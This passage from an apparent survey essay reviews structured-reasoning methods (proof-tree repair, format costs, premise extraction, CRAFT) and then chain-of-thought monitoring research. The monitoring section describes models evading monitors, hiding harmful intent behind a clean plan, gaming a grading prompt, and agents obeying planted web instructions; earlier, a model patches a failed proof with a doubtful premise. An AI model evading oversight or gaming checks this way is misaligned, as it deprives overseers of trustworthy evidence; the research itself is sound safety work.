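5. If the prover succeeds, the conclusion becomes a premise for the step above. If it fails, the system uses the prover's error report to find the sentences responsible. The language model rewrites only those sentences, and the prover tries the same step again.

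The group's earlier systems, Explanation-Refiner and Faithful-Refiner, revise the whole explanation after a failure. Quan and colleagues compared both with LLM-TP Tree on 150 EntailmentBank questions, using five language models. After repairs, the prover verified 69% to 79% of LLM-TP Tree's explanations, depending on the language model, compared with 44% to 52% for Faithful-Refiner and 13% to 28% for Explanation-Refiner. The paper's headline gain of 48.9 points is over Explanation-Refiner, the weaker of the two earlier systems, and the average gain over Faithful-Refiner is about 25 points.

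Before any repairs, LLM-TP Tree and Faithful-Refiner both had about 20% of their explanations verified, so the tree did not help the models get the argument right the first time. Its advantage appeared during repair, where knowing which step failed should help. Splitting the sentences into small claims also helped a lot. Without it, the final verification rate with GPT-4o fell from 70% to 53%, only about nine points above Faithful-Refiner. Repair is also slow, taking about four rounds of more than two minutes each for an EntailmentBank explanation with GPT-4o.

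A verified explanation is valid, but its premises may still be false. In Quan and colleagues' main illustration, the premises include that Rosa's father is a building contractor and that building contractors oversee construction sites. The hypothesis is that Rosa is the daughter of someone who oversees traffic. The prover correctly finds that this does not follow. The language model then repairs the tree by adding the premise that whoever oversees a construction site also oversees traffic. The proof now succeeds, although the new premise is very doubtful.

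The repair has turned a gap in the reasoning into a questionable premise. A person who reads the tree can now see that premise and reject it, but anyone who relies on the prover's verdict alone could be misled. The verification rates measure how often the system arrives at a valid argument, and some of those arguments may depend on premises like this one.

The prover also checks the translation into logic, not the original English. Quan and colleagues warn that a proof can be valid in the formal language and still misrepresent the original text. They add that their logic may be unable to express background knowledge, time or possibility. These problems matter much more in a medical or legal argument than in a puzzle.

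### Does a required format make models less accurate?

The most common objection to explicit structure is that models reason worse when they have to follow a format. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found early evidence for this in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, where they asked five models to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 76% in free text, 49% with a prescribed JSON layout, and 75% in JSON without a prescribed layout.

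Some of the losses had simple causes. On a letter puzzle, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo's JSON responses always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model was in effect answering without reasoning first. JSON did well on several classification tasks and substantially improved one model's score at choosing among 49 possible diseases.

Newer models often do better. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. All six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points when the prompt merely asked for the format. The losses were mostly larger when software also blocked output that broke the format's rules, but most of the loss came from the request itself. Three of the four closed models gained slightly when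 the prompt asked for a format but nothing enforced it. The science questions showed few significant effects in either direction, so the evidence of harm comes mainly from mathematics and logic puzzles.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the cost depends on how close a task is to the limit of what the model can do. Asking for JSON usually makes a prompt longer and more demanding, so Fan added a control: a detailed prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose. These are the scores on 100 difficult competition problems:

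| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet lost almost no accuracy. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini lost some to the longer instructions and much more to JSON. Haiku's result seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model, but Fan's JSON layout was elaborate, and much of Haiku's loss came from responses that hit the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when the limit was four times as long.

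Fan also tested 300 questions in law, physics and philosophy. JSON lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 19.3 points and GPT-4o's by 10.7, while Haiku and Sonnet gained slightly. JSON also lowered the score of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, from 96.2% to 91.0% on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but the difference was only seven problems out of 133.

Very small models are at greater risk. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that such a model may need its output to work through the problem, and that a rigid format can lead it to give a wrong answer in a valid format. Training may help. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to improve accuracy under a required format, and its tests include ARC questions.

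None of these experiments used proof trees. A JSON layout mainly adds labels and punctuation, while a tree requires the model to identify the premises of every step. That could make the task harder, or it could help by excluding irrelevant facts. The closest evidence is encouraging. Ling and colleagues had one model write both ordinary chains and chains with premise links, and the links did not generally reduce accuracy. Selection-Inference improved accuracy. But most of those problems were short and stated nearly all the facts the model needed. A strong model might well be less accurate on a hard problem if it had to write a tree while still looking for the answer.

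### Reasoning first and writing the tree afterwards

The model can reason in any form, settle on an answer, and then write a tree as a separate argument for the checker. For the refrigerator problem, it would first write its trace, including the mistaken idea that the kitchen cools, and then write a tree that leaves that idea out. If the checker wanted the missing premise that the kitchen is closed and insulated, the model could add it without solving the problem again.

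Experiments with other formats support this approach. Tam and colleagues found that answering in free text and converting the result afterwards was nearly as accurate as free text alone. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 54.3% when it reasoned in JSON, 82.0% when it reasoned first and formatted afterwards, and 89.0% with no format at all. By Fan's measure, formatting afterwards recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini.

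Reasoning models already think before they answer, and Lee and colleagues report that this also recovers much of the lost accuracy. But thinking first may not be enough to produce a well-written argument. When they asked the open model Qwen3-32B for essays and other writing in LaTeX, quality fell by 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 points with it. When the model wrote freely first and converted the text to LaTeX in a second pass, the losses were 0.5 and 2.6 points. This suggests having the model explain its answer in prose first and then convert the explanation into a tree.

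Separating the two stages also makes the EntailmentBank task more useful. EntailmentWriter needed the answer before it could write a tree, which was a disadvantage in 2022. In a two-stage system, the first stage supplies the answer, and the second does the same task as EntailmentWriter. However, a real first stage will sometimes supply a wrong answer. EntailmentBank supplies only correct ones, so good scores on it don't show whether a model would write an equally convincing tree for a wrong answer.

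The main benefit is that a checker can accept an argument if its premises are true and each conclusion follows, whether the model found the answer by careful reasoning, from memory or by a lucky guess. Mathematicians likewise check a published proof without asking for a record of every failed attempt. The checker also has much less to read. And a developer could reward the model for good trees while putting no direct pressure on its reasoning trace, which Korbak and colleagues consider valuable for monitoring.

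A proof tree written afterwards need not reflect how the model reached its answer, so a checker who relies on the tree gives up evidence about the model. To find out whether the model is trying to cheat, the checker would still need to read the trace.

Outside mathematics, an argument's origin matters even to someone who cares only about the conclusion, because new information may undermine an everyday argument in a way it can't undermine a valid proof. For example, if the question is whether an open refrigerator will warm the kitchen in the first few minutes, a tree could truthfully explain why an open refrigerator warms a room but omit that this one is full of frozen food. Every premise would be true and every step reasonable, yet the answer could be wrong. A model that has already settled on an answer can include only the premises that support it. Checking each step against its premises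 won't reveal this, because the omitted fact isn't in the tree.

One possible remedy is to ask for a tree for each plausible answer, as Entailer tried to prove every option in a multiple-choice question. A tree for "the kitchen cools at first" would have to include the frozen food. This would work best if a different model wrote the opposing tree, since it would not be biased by having given the first answer. But the checker would then have to weigh two arguments whose steps may all be reasonable, which is harder than checking the steps of one.

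## The case for recovering premise links from a finished chain of thought

Natural Program requires the reasoning model to cite its premises as it goes, and the two-stage approach requires it to write a second text afterwards. In another approach, the model writes its chain of thought in any format, and a second program, usually also a language model, reads the finished text and adds the premise links. The checker then has the original wording, including false starts, and a dependency graph showing which steps to read together.

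Premise links can be recovered from text that already exists, including text from models whose developers never planned for it. Recovering them can't make the reasoning model less accurate, because its instructions don't change. A checker who doubts the links can have a different model extract them again. But the extractor may get links wrong, and it can only link what the text contains.

### How PARC finds a step's premises

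Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, worked out a method of this kind for mathematics. They call the result a PARC, short for premise-augmented reasoning chain. The method starts from a solution divided into steps s₁, s₂ and so on, and treats the question as step 0. The premises of a step sᵢ are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

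1. Pᵢ is enough to verify the step. If F is 1 when a step can be verified and 0 when it can't, then F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1.
2. Pᵢ contains nothing superfluous. Without any one member sⱼ, the rest are no longer enough, so F(sᵢ | Pᵢ \ {sⱼ}) = 0.

In the refrigerator trace, line 6 is the conclusion that the heat taken from the room returns to it. Its premises are line 4, that a refrigerator releases heat into the room, and line 5, that the air inside is the room's air. Line 6 does not follow from either one alone.

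The definition assumes that the earlier steps contain everything a step needs. But ordinary prose often leaves out what any reader knows, as in the example where a pear floats because it is less dense than water, and then no set of earlier steps is strictly sufficient. When Mukherjee and colleagues had a model label premises for their test set, they solved this problem for mathematics by telling it to treat general mathematical principles as part of the question (step 0). Doing the same for law or medicine would mean adding a whole field's background knowledge to the question.

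They tried two ways of finding the premises. The first uses one query per step, which gives the model the question, all the earlier steps and the step itself, and has it list the premises. The second uses one query for each pair of steps to check whether the earlier one is a premise of the later one. An eight-step trace needs eight queries with the first method and 28 with the second, even before counting the question as a possible premise.

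Pairwise queries require more computation and also have a logical problem, because premises often work only jointly. Under this method's formula, read literally, an earlier step counts as a premise only if the later step can be verified from it alone. Line 6 can't be verified from line 4 alone or from line 5 alone, so it would end up with no premises. A sensible model will probably apply a looser test, whether the earlier step contributes, but then it is unclear whether indirect contributions count. Line 4 contributes to line 8 through line 6, and a model that considers only lines 4 and 8 may well link them directly.

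Mukherjee and colleagues found that pairwise queries led models to mark indirect premises as direct. They measured this with precision, the share of marked premises that are real, and recall, the share of real premises that the model marks. On grade-school solutions with correct answers, switching from one query per step to pairwise queries raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7% to 99.0% but cut its precision from 89.4% to 75.3%. On solutions with planted errors, both measures fell, with recall dropping from 94.7% to 79.4%. Asking once per step took fewer queries and usually worked better.

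### Checking each step and following errors forward

Once each step is linked to its premises, a language model checks it twice. In the first check, the model is given only the step and looks for a miscalculation. In the second, it is given the question, the step and the step's premises, and is told to assume the premises are correct and decide whether the step follows.

A program then follows the links through the graph and marks a step as an accumulation error if it passes both checks but rests on a faulty premise. A step counts as correct only if its premises do, so the steps that depend on a marked step are marked too. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that earlier methods for locating errors mostly discarded everything after the first mistake.

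Suppose the refrigerator trace contained an error in its first premise, and the model reasoned correctly from there. Lines 4 to 8 might then look like this:

| Line | Text | Premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A refrigerator destroys the heat in the air inside it. | None | Error |
| 5 | With the door open, the air inside is the room's air. | None | Correct |
| 6 | So the refrigerator destroys heat from the room. | 4, 5 | Accumulation error |
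| 7 | The motor adds heat, but less than the refrigerator takes from the air inside. | None | Correct |
| 8 | So the room cools. | 6, 7 | Accumulation error |

Someone repairing this argument has to correct line 4 and redo lines 6 and 8, but can keep lines 5 and 7. Line 2 of the trace, the abandoned idea that cold air from the door cools the kitchen, is also wrong, but no later line uses it, so the error doesn't affect them. A method that discarded everything after the first mistake would have thrown out the whole argument at line 2.

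Line 4 is the one PARC might misjudge. It contains no calculation, so it passes the first check. It doesn't follow from the question, but neither does the true statement that a refrigerator releases the heat into the room. A checker that followed its instructions strictly would have to treat the two statements alike, because telling them apart requires knowledge of refrigerators. This seldom matters in word problems, where the question supplies the facts. Outside mathematics, the method would need a separate judgement of whether each unsupported statement is true, which was the purpose of Entailer's premise scores.

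Showing the checker only a step's premises is also riskier outside mathematics, because there one more fact can overturn an inference. Suppose an early line of the trace mentions that the refrigerator is full of frozen food, and the final lines, about the first few minutes, don't use that fact. The extractor would correctly leave it out of their premises, and the checker would then approve each step without the fact that should have changed its verdict.

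### Results on short mathematical solutions

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from four collections of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, the grade-school problems used in early chain-of-thought work, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions. The final set has 607: 203 with the right answer, 214 with a wrong one, and 190 in which GPT-4o planted an error in a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match. Nearly half of the faulty steps are accumulation errors.

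OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked a tenth of the data and disagreed with the model's premise labels in 4 of 71 samples and its error labels in 5. The scores below therefore measure agreement with o1-preview, which is slightly unreliable. They come from using one query per step, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Extractor | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | GSM8K F1 | MATH precision | MATH recall | MATH F1 |
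|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 69.4 | 89.8 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 75.7 | 51.0 | 82.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 57.7 |

Harder problems mainly lowered precision, which is less harmful than lower recall. If the extractor marks a premise that a step doesn't need, the checker usually just reads an extra sentence. If it misses one, a sound step can look unsupported. Without line 5, for example, a checker has no reason to think that the heat released into the kitchen came from the kitchen. A missed link to a faulty step can also make later steps look sound, because the program can no longer carry the error forward to them.

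Mukherjee and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that an extra premise does no harm. If the extractor wrongly linked line 6 of the original, sound trace to the abandoned line 2, the program would flag lines 6 and 8 for a mistake that neither relies on.

The next table shows how often each checker gave a step the right label (correct, faulty in itself, or an accumulation error). Each checker was tested both with all the earlier steps and with only the premises it had extracted itself.

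| Checker | GSM8K, all steps | GSM8K, premises only | MATH, all steps | MATH, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 79.8% | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1% | 80.6% | 67.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 81.9% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 60.2% | 54.9% |

Mukherjee and colleagues summarize the gain as 6 to 16 points, but results for individual models and datasets range from a loss of 5.3 points (Llama 3.1 8B on MATH) to a gain of 17.5 (Qwen 2.5 72B on GSM8K). Llama 3.1 8B benefited least, gaining an average of about 2 points over the four datasets. Small size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen 2.5 7B gained between 9.5 and 14.8 points on each dataset.

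Much of the gain comes from labelling accumulation errors. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 44.9% on these errors, but only from 48.2% to 55.1% on steps that were faulty in themselves. When the model was shown all the steps, it had to choose the label itself, and calling an accumulation error an ordinary error counted as wrong. With premise links, a program works out the label from the graph, which helps with repairing an argument but doesn't uncover any further mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B, however, did get much better at finding the original mistakes, improving from 60.9% to 75.3%.

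The two prompts also differed in how they set up the task. With all the steps shown, the model had to choose among several labels at once and mark a step as correct unless it found a specific error. The PARC version covered arithmetic and logic in separate questions, which may have helped by itself. Natural Program's comparison changed only the statements shown and still gained 12 points, so the links probably account for a good part of the improvement.

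Stricter checking produced more false alarms. On MATH solutions with the right answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%. Each false alarm also affects later steps in the graph, because the program marks every step that depends on the rejected one.

The larger models' scores barely changed in most cases when they received o1-preview's premises in place of their own, so finding the premises was not what limited them. Even with those premises, GPT-4o identified only 60.0% of the original errors in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, because it misjudged steps. All the checkers here are from 2024, and a stronger model might do much better.

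The checkers also did better on planted errors than on natural ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65.2% in solutions that Llama got wrong on its own. So a demonstration with a planted error, like the refrigerator table, makes the task look easier than it is.

PERL's solutions are short and already divided into steps, about seven on average. They are also almost linear, with a longest dependency path of about six steps, so an extractor that linked each step to the one before it would often be right. A small model wrote them all, and its mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of a leading model on a hard problem. ReasoningFlow is a scheme for labelling a different kind of text, traces of many pages with changes of plan and several approaches.

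### Separating statements from evidence in logic puzzles

Outside mathematics, fewer tests exist and the scores look much worse. LLM-SR, a contest at the ACL 2025 XLLM workshop, used chains of thought that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written for LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles written in prose. Participants had to build a system that listed the conditions in the question, picked out the statements the reasoning arrived at, paired each with its evidence, and judged whether the evidence was enough. They received 24 annotated examples and could build only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though they could use other models to prepare training data.

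In the organizers' example, seven students each go to the United Kingdom or the United States. G goes to the United States, and U must go to a different country from G. These two facts are sufficient evidence for the statement "U must go to the UK".

*LLMSR@XLLM25* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system and compares it with the runner-up and with two models that were only prompted. The scores below are F1 out of 100. The last column counts a pair only if the system both extracted it and judged it correctly.

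| System | Conditions | Statements | Pairs | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | 73.0 | 42.4 | 18.1 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 81.9 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| Second place | 78.5 | 54.3 | 23.6 | 15.7 |
| First place | 81.2 | 55.1 | 22.4 | 17.1 |

Performance drops most when a system has to attach evidence to a statement, which is the equivalent of finding premise links. The winning team first looked for evidence close to each statement, but found that it often spans several steps. For example, a sentence that begins "From above, we can conclude" may rest on everything established so far. They therefore searched the whole chain of thought for each statement's evidence. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model to extract statements, penalizing it for breaking rules such as a 50-word limit, but could not extend this training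 to evidence.

Li, Wan and Sui (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, came fifth with a prompted model and no training. On the second of the contest's two test sets, their system scored 47.3 for statements, 20.2 for statement-evidence pairs and 11.6 for pairs judged correctly. It lost far more in finding the evidence than in judging it, which suggests that extraction was the main bottleneck, although they conclude that it was judging the logic. Le and Dang (2025), in *LLMSR@XLLM25*, used a separate model trained to recognize entailment to do the judging. They came seventh, and their scores fell in the same pattern, from 47.1 to 15.6 to 10.2.

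Some of this failure comes from the scoring, as it did with EntailmentBank. A match required a score above 0.9 on a measure that combines similarity in meaning with shared wording. A system could therefore find the right evidence and still fail because it quoted a little more or less than the annotator had. That may be why DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, did worse at pairing than an 8-billion-parameter model.

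The labels themselves are open to question. In the organizers' example, the reasoning dismisses condition 2 because nobody has said where L goes, and condition 5 because nobody has said where Z goes. The two inferences have the same form, yet the annotation accepts the second and rejects the first. The rejection could be defended on the grounds that U goes to the United Kingdom, which together with condition 2 means that L cannot, so condition 2 does matter. But U's destination is not in the evidence listed for the statement, and under the contest's own rule the label should depend on that evidence alone. The annotators seem to have judged whether the statement was true rather than whether the evidence supports it.

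Models that prepare training data can make similar mistakes. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a third-place entry that used about 1,350 examples annotated by GPT-4o. In one puzzle, one member of a group of eight knows three of the others, three members know two each, and four know one each. The correct conclusion is that some members may know others only from television or a briefing. The numbers of acquaintances add up to 13, but the total would be even if they were all mutual, so somebody must know a person who doesn't know them. GPT-4o's annotation is in the right format but omits this argument. It cites "varying familiarity levels" as the evidence and marks the inference as supported.

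### Turning fact-checkers' explanations into argument graphs

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, applied the idea to more practical text. They used 84 false health claims, each citing a real study that it misrepresents. Experts from HealthFeedback, a fact-checking site, had already explained what was wrong with each claim. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B then read the cited studies, judged the claims and explained their verdicts.

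For explanations that reached the right verdict, GPT-5 copied out the relevant passages and arranged them in a graph. The graph runs from the claim through the study's setting and findings to a premise that explains the mismatch, and ends with the name of a fallacy. An explanation that finds two fallacies produces two such paths. This task is simpler than PARC's, because the researchers fixed the shape of the graph in advance and GPT-5 only had to fill in the parts.

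A model's path matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and its parts had a similar meaning. Only 19.0% of GPT-5's paths, 11.9% of Claude's and 10.2% of Qwen's did. The team then checked whether each remaining path was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict, which are close to the criteria that Weir and colleagues borrowed from informal logic. Including the paths that passed raised the share of acceptable reasoning to about 82% for GPT-5, 87% for Claude and 80% for Qwen.

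The gap between the two sets of figures is a reason for caution about every score that depends on matching a reference, including those from EntailmentBank and LLM-SR. In one case, about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the expert faulted the claim for a hasty generalization. The model's output included that fallacy and a second path, which faulted the claim for leaving out relevant evidence and also passed the checks. Other mismatches may be differences in what a fallacy is called. The three models showed only moderate agreement about which fallacy a claim committed.

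The acceptance figures are less secure than the matching ones. The three models that wrote the explanations also judged relevance and sufficiency, and GPT-5 built the graphs as well. An automatic test of grounding rejected many sound passages, so one researcher rechecked them, knowing which model had written each. After the recheck, paths that were grounded but differed from the expert's rose from 62.7% to 74.7% of all GPT-5's paths. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single annotator for this work and ran no significance tests. Claude's high acceptance rate also covers fewer claims, because Claude called the claims incorrect in only 45% of runs, compared with about 74% for the other two models.

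All 84 claims were false, so an explanation that attacked the claim always reached the correct conclusion. A checker would need to know how the graphs look when a model wrongly attacks a true claim. If the paths in those graphs were equally well grounded and seemed equally sufficient, the graph would make the model's reasoning clearer without helping anyone decide whether to believe it.

### Merging several traces into one graph

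Links recovered from one trace inherit its omissions and mistakes. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Natural Program) introduces CRAFT, which tries to avoid this by combining five traces of the same problem. It assumes that correct steps are more likely than mistakes to recur across traces.

CRAFT first removes steps that share unusually little vocabulary with the rest. A language model then turns each trace into a graph and outputs a confidence score for each link. A link's weight within a trace is 70% this score and 30% the overlap in wording between the two steps it connects. CRAFT averages the weight over the five traces, counting zero where the link is absent, and deletes links that average less than 0.3. Finally, it puts the remaining steps in order, and the model writes a new trace from them, one step at a time.

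These settings amount to a voting rule. CRAFT always deletes a link that appears in only one trace, because its average weight is at most 1/5, or 0.2. It keeps a link that appears in two traces if the link's weight averages at least 0.75 in those two.

The group reports better accuracy and trace quality on logic and mathematics problems. Voting works when different traces make different mistakes, but a tempting mistake is likely to appear in several traces. Suppose four of the five refrigerator traces stop at "cold air comes out of the open door, so the kitchen cools", and only one accounts for where the heat goes. The links in the correct argument appear only once each, so CRAFT deletes them and writes a clean trace for the wrong answer.

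The same group tested whether knowing the right answer helped four recent models find faulty steps. It made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons, and in the twelfth the effect was tiny. The researchers conclude that the difficulty probably comes from how traces are structured. The result more directly suggests that knowing the right answer doesn't help an automated checker find where an argument went wrong.

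The steps that CRAFT deletes may be more useful to a person checking the argument than the trace it writes, because they show where the five attempts disagreed. In the refrigerator example, the checker most needs to see the one deleted question about where the heat goes.

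## The case for monitoring the trace as it stands

CRAFT could also delete signs of cheating, since a remark about how to fool the grader might appear in only one trace out of five and support no conclusion. People who favor monitoring therefore keep the whole trace, including false starts. They value it as evidence of what the model is trying to do, whether or not the steps form a proof.

Developers already use this kind of monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one leading model typically reviews another's actions and the text in which that model plans them. This means the checker may be about as capable as the model it checks. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors its leading models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

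### From hard tasks to visible intent

Korbak and colleagues made the case for monitoring in July 2025, in a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organizations. It contains no experiments of its own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, require long planning and reasoning.
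2. A Transformer must write out intermediate results to do this.
3. The chain of thought is in language that people can understand, because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.
4. Training that rewards only final answers does not directly penalize the text for revealing a bad intention.
5. A model that is planning serious harm will therefore often write something that a monitor can recognize.

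This implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. An agent that compares six suppliers over several pages may have to write down their prices to keep track of them, but it may need no text to favor the supplier whose brochure contains a hidden instruction to do so.

Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But an agent that controls a company's payments could do great damage with one transfer, and people are giving agents more tasks of this sort.

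Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite agents that followed instructions planted on a web page and wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor can catch this, but the model doesn't have to write such a sentence. The absence of a harmful plan from the trace is some evidence that the model had none if the plan would have been too complicated to form without writing, but it shows very little if the model could have formed the plan without text.

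A monitor doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. If it wrongly flags one harmless action in five, and trying again takes little time or compute, the system can have the model propose another action. Researchers can also learn from traces when the model has done nothing harmful. For example, a trace may show that the model remembered a test question, or that it failed because of a bug in the test.

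### Why readable traces may not last

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently build and train models. Earlier models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or rated, which kept their language close to ordinary English. Reinforcement learning on final answers has no such effect, and much more of it may cause the language to drift.

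Developers may also start to reward the chain of thought itself for being short, inoffensive or logically valid. The model could then learn to write reasoning that scores well but reflects its decisions less faithfully. Korbak and colleagues do not rule out such training, which might also make models reason more safely, but they want developers to weigh the loss of faithfulness.

Rewarding a model for valid steps in its trace is one of the pressures they describe, so using proof structure this way threatens monitoring. Even a separate tree written afterwards could put some indirect pressure on the trace, because the same weights produce both texts. A model trained to write presentable trees might start writing more presentable traces too.

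Showing traces to the public carries a similar risk. Users could spot problems and report them, but fear of embarrassment would give developers a reason to train the traces to look safe. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way.

An architecture that reasons without text would remove the evidence altogether, but not every alternative to writing one word at a time does so. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared the open model Gemma with a version that generates text by diffusion, refining many words at once. The two were about equally easy to monitor, although the diffusion model wrote shorter chains of thought. The diffusion model never misbehaved on the questions meant to elicit misbehavior, so the comparison lacked this important kind of case.

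In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two indirect signs of trouble: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026, could evade monitors when instructed to.

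A model's control over its chain of thought is only a rough guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the correlation depended on the measure of monitorability and on what the models had to do to their text, such as add something, change its style or leave something out.

### Measuring legibility and coverage

The inexpensive rating method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers more than legibility. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two questions:

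- **Legibility:** Can the person who asked the question read and follow the text? It must be in the same language as the question.
- **Coverage:** Does the text contain all the reasoning that this person would need to reach the same output, without adding any non-trivial steps?

Emmons and colleagues grade only correct answers to hard questions. On an easy question, the text may merely justify an answer the model already had. On a question the model got wrong, the text may be poor just because the model was confused.

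They first tried the grader on one chemistry problem. They made a good solution steadily worse by substituting flowery or meaningless language or by removing parts of the derivation, and revised the grading prompt until the scores were as expected. They then damaged a larger set of chains automatically. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Deleting important steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

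The main test used undamaged chains from five reasoning models. The questions came from hard collections such as Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, and the AIME mathematics competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
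| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar grades when it replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, but this is only weak evidence against favoritism because both graders belong to the same family as the two models with the highest legibility. A few chains scored low on coverage. In some of GPT-OSS's chains, the correct final answer never appeared in the reasoning, and some of DeepSeek-R1's left out most of the necessary calculations. The models must have found those answers in some way that the text did not show.

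These scores describe models that are not trying to hide anything, so Emmons and colleagues call the method a complement to adversarial tests, in which researchers have a model try to deceive its monitor. A deceptive model could write a clear and complete plan for a safe response and then produce a harmful one, and neither score would reveal the switch. It could also exploit the grading prompt, which gives a full coverage score to a model that admits to guessing on a multiple-choice question. The method works better as an early warning, because if ordinary traces become hard to follow, a monitor will probably have trouble with deceptive ones too.

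### When the trace helps more than the actions

Legibility and coverage do not show whether a monitor would actually catch anything. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure this directly, and their work later appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference. The evaluations are of three kinds, which an agent that approves expense claims can illustrate:

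- **Intervention:** Researchers change the input, for example by adding that the claimant is a friend of the manager. They run the task with and without the change to see whether it affects the agent's behavior. The monitor then has to detect that influence in the reasoning.
- **Process:** The monitor looks for the steps needed to do the task, such as comparing the receipts with the amount claimed.
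- **Outcome property:** The monitor uses the reasoning to predict something about the final response, such as whether it approves a claim that breaks the rules.

A monitor that flags everything would catch every problem, so the scoring has to take account of false alarms. For outcome properties, *The First Few Tokens Matter* uses the geometric mean of sensitivity, the share of problem cases that the monitor flags, and specificity, the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone:

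g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

If a monitor flags 90% of the improper approvals but also 40% of the proper ones, its sensitivity is 0.9, its specificity is 0.6 and its g-mean is about 0.73. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of 0, so its g-mean is also 0.

Interventions need a different calculation, because the agent might have behaved the same way without the change. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this. Suppose a planted hint raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 80%. Then at least 60 of every 80 successes with the hint, or 75%, are due to it. If the monitor attributes 60% of all successes with the hint to it, the monitor's score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. A monitor that blamed the hint every time would get the maximum score of 1, so this measure also needs a separate check for false alarms.

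OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* notes that Guan and colleagues found longer chains of thought generally easier to monitor. This is a reason not to replace a trace with a short proof, even a very good one.

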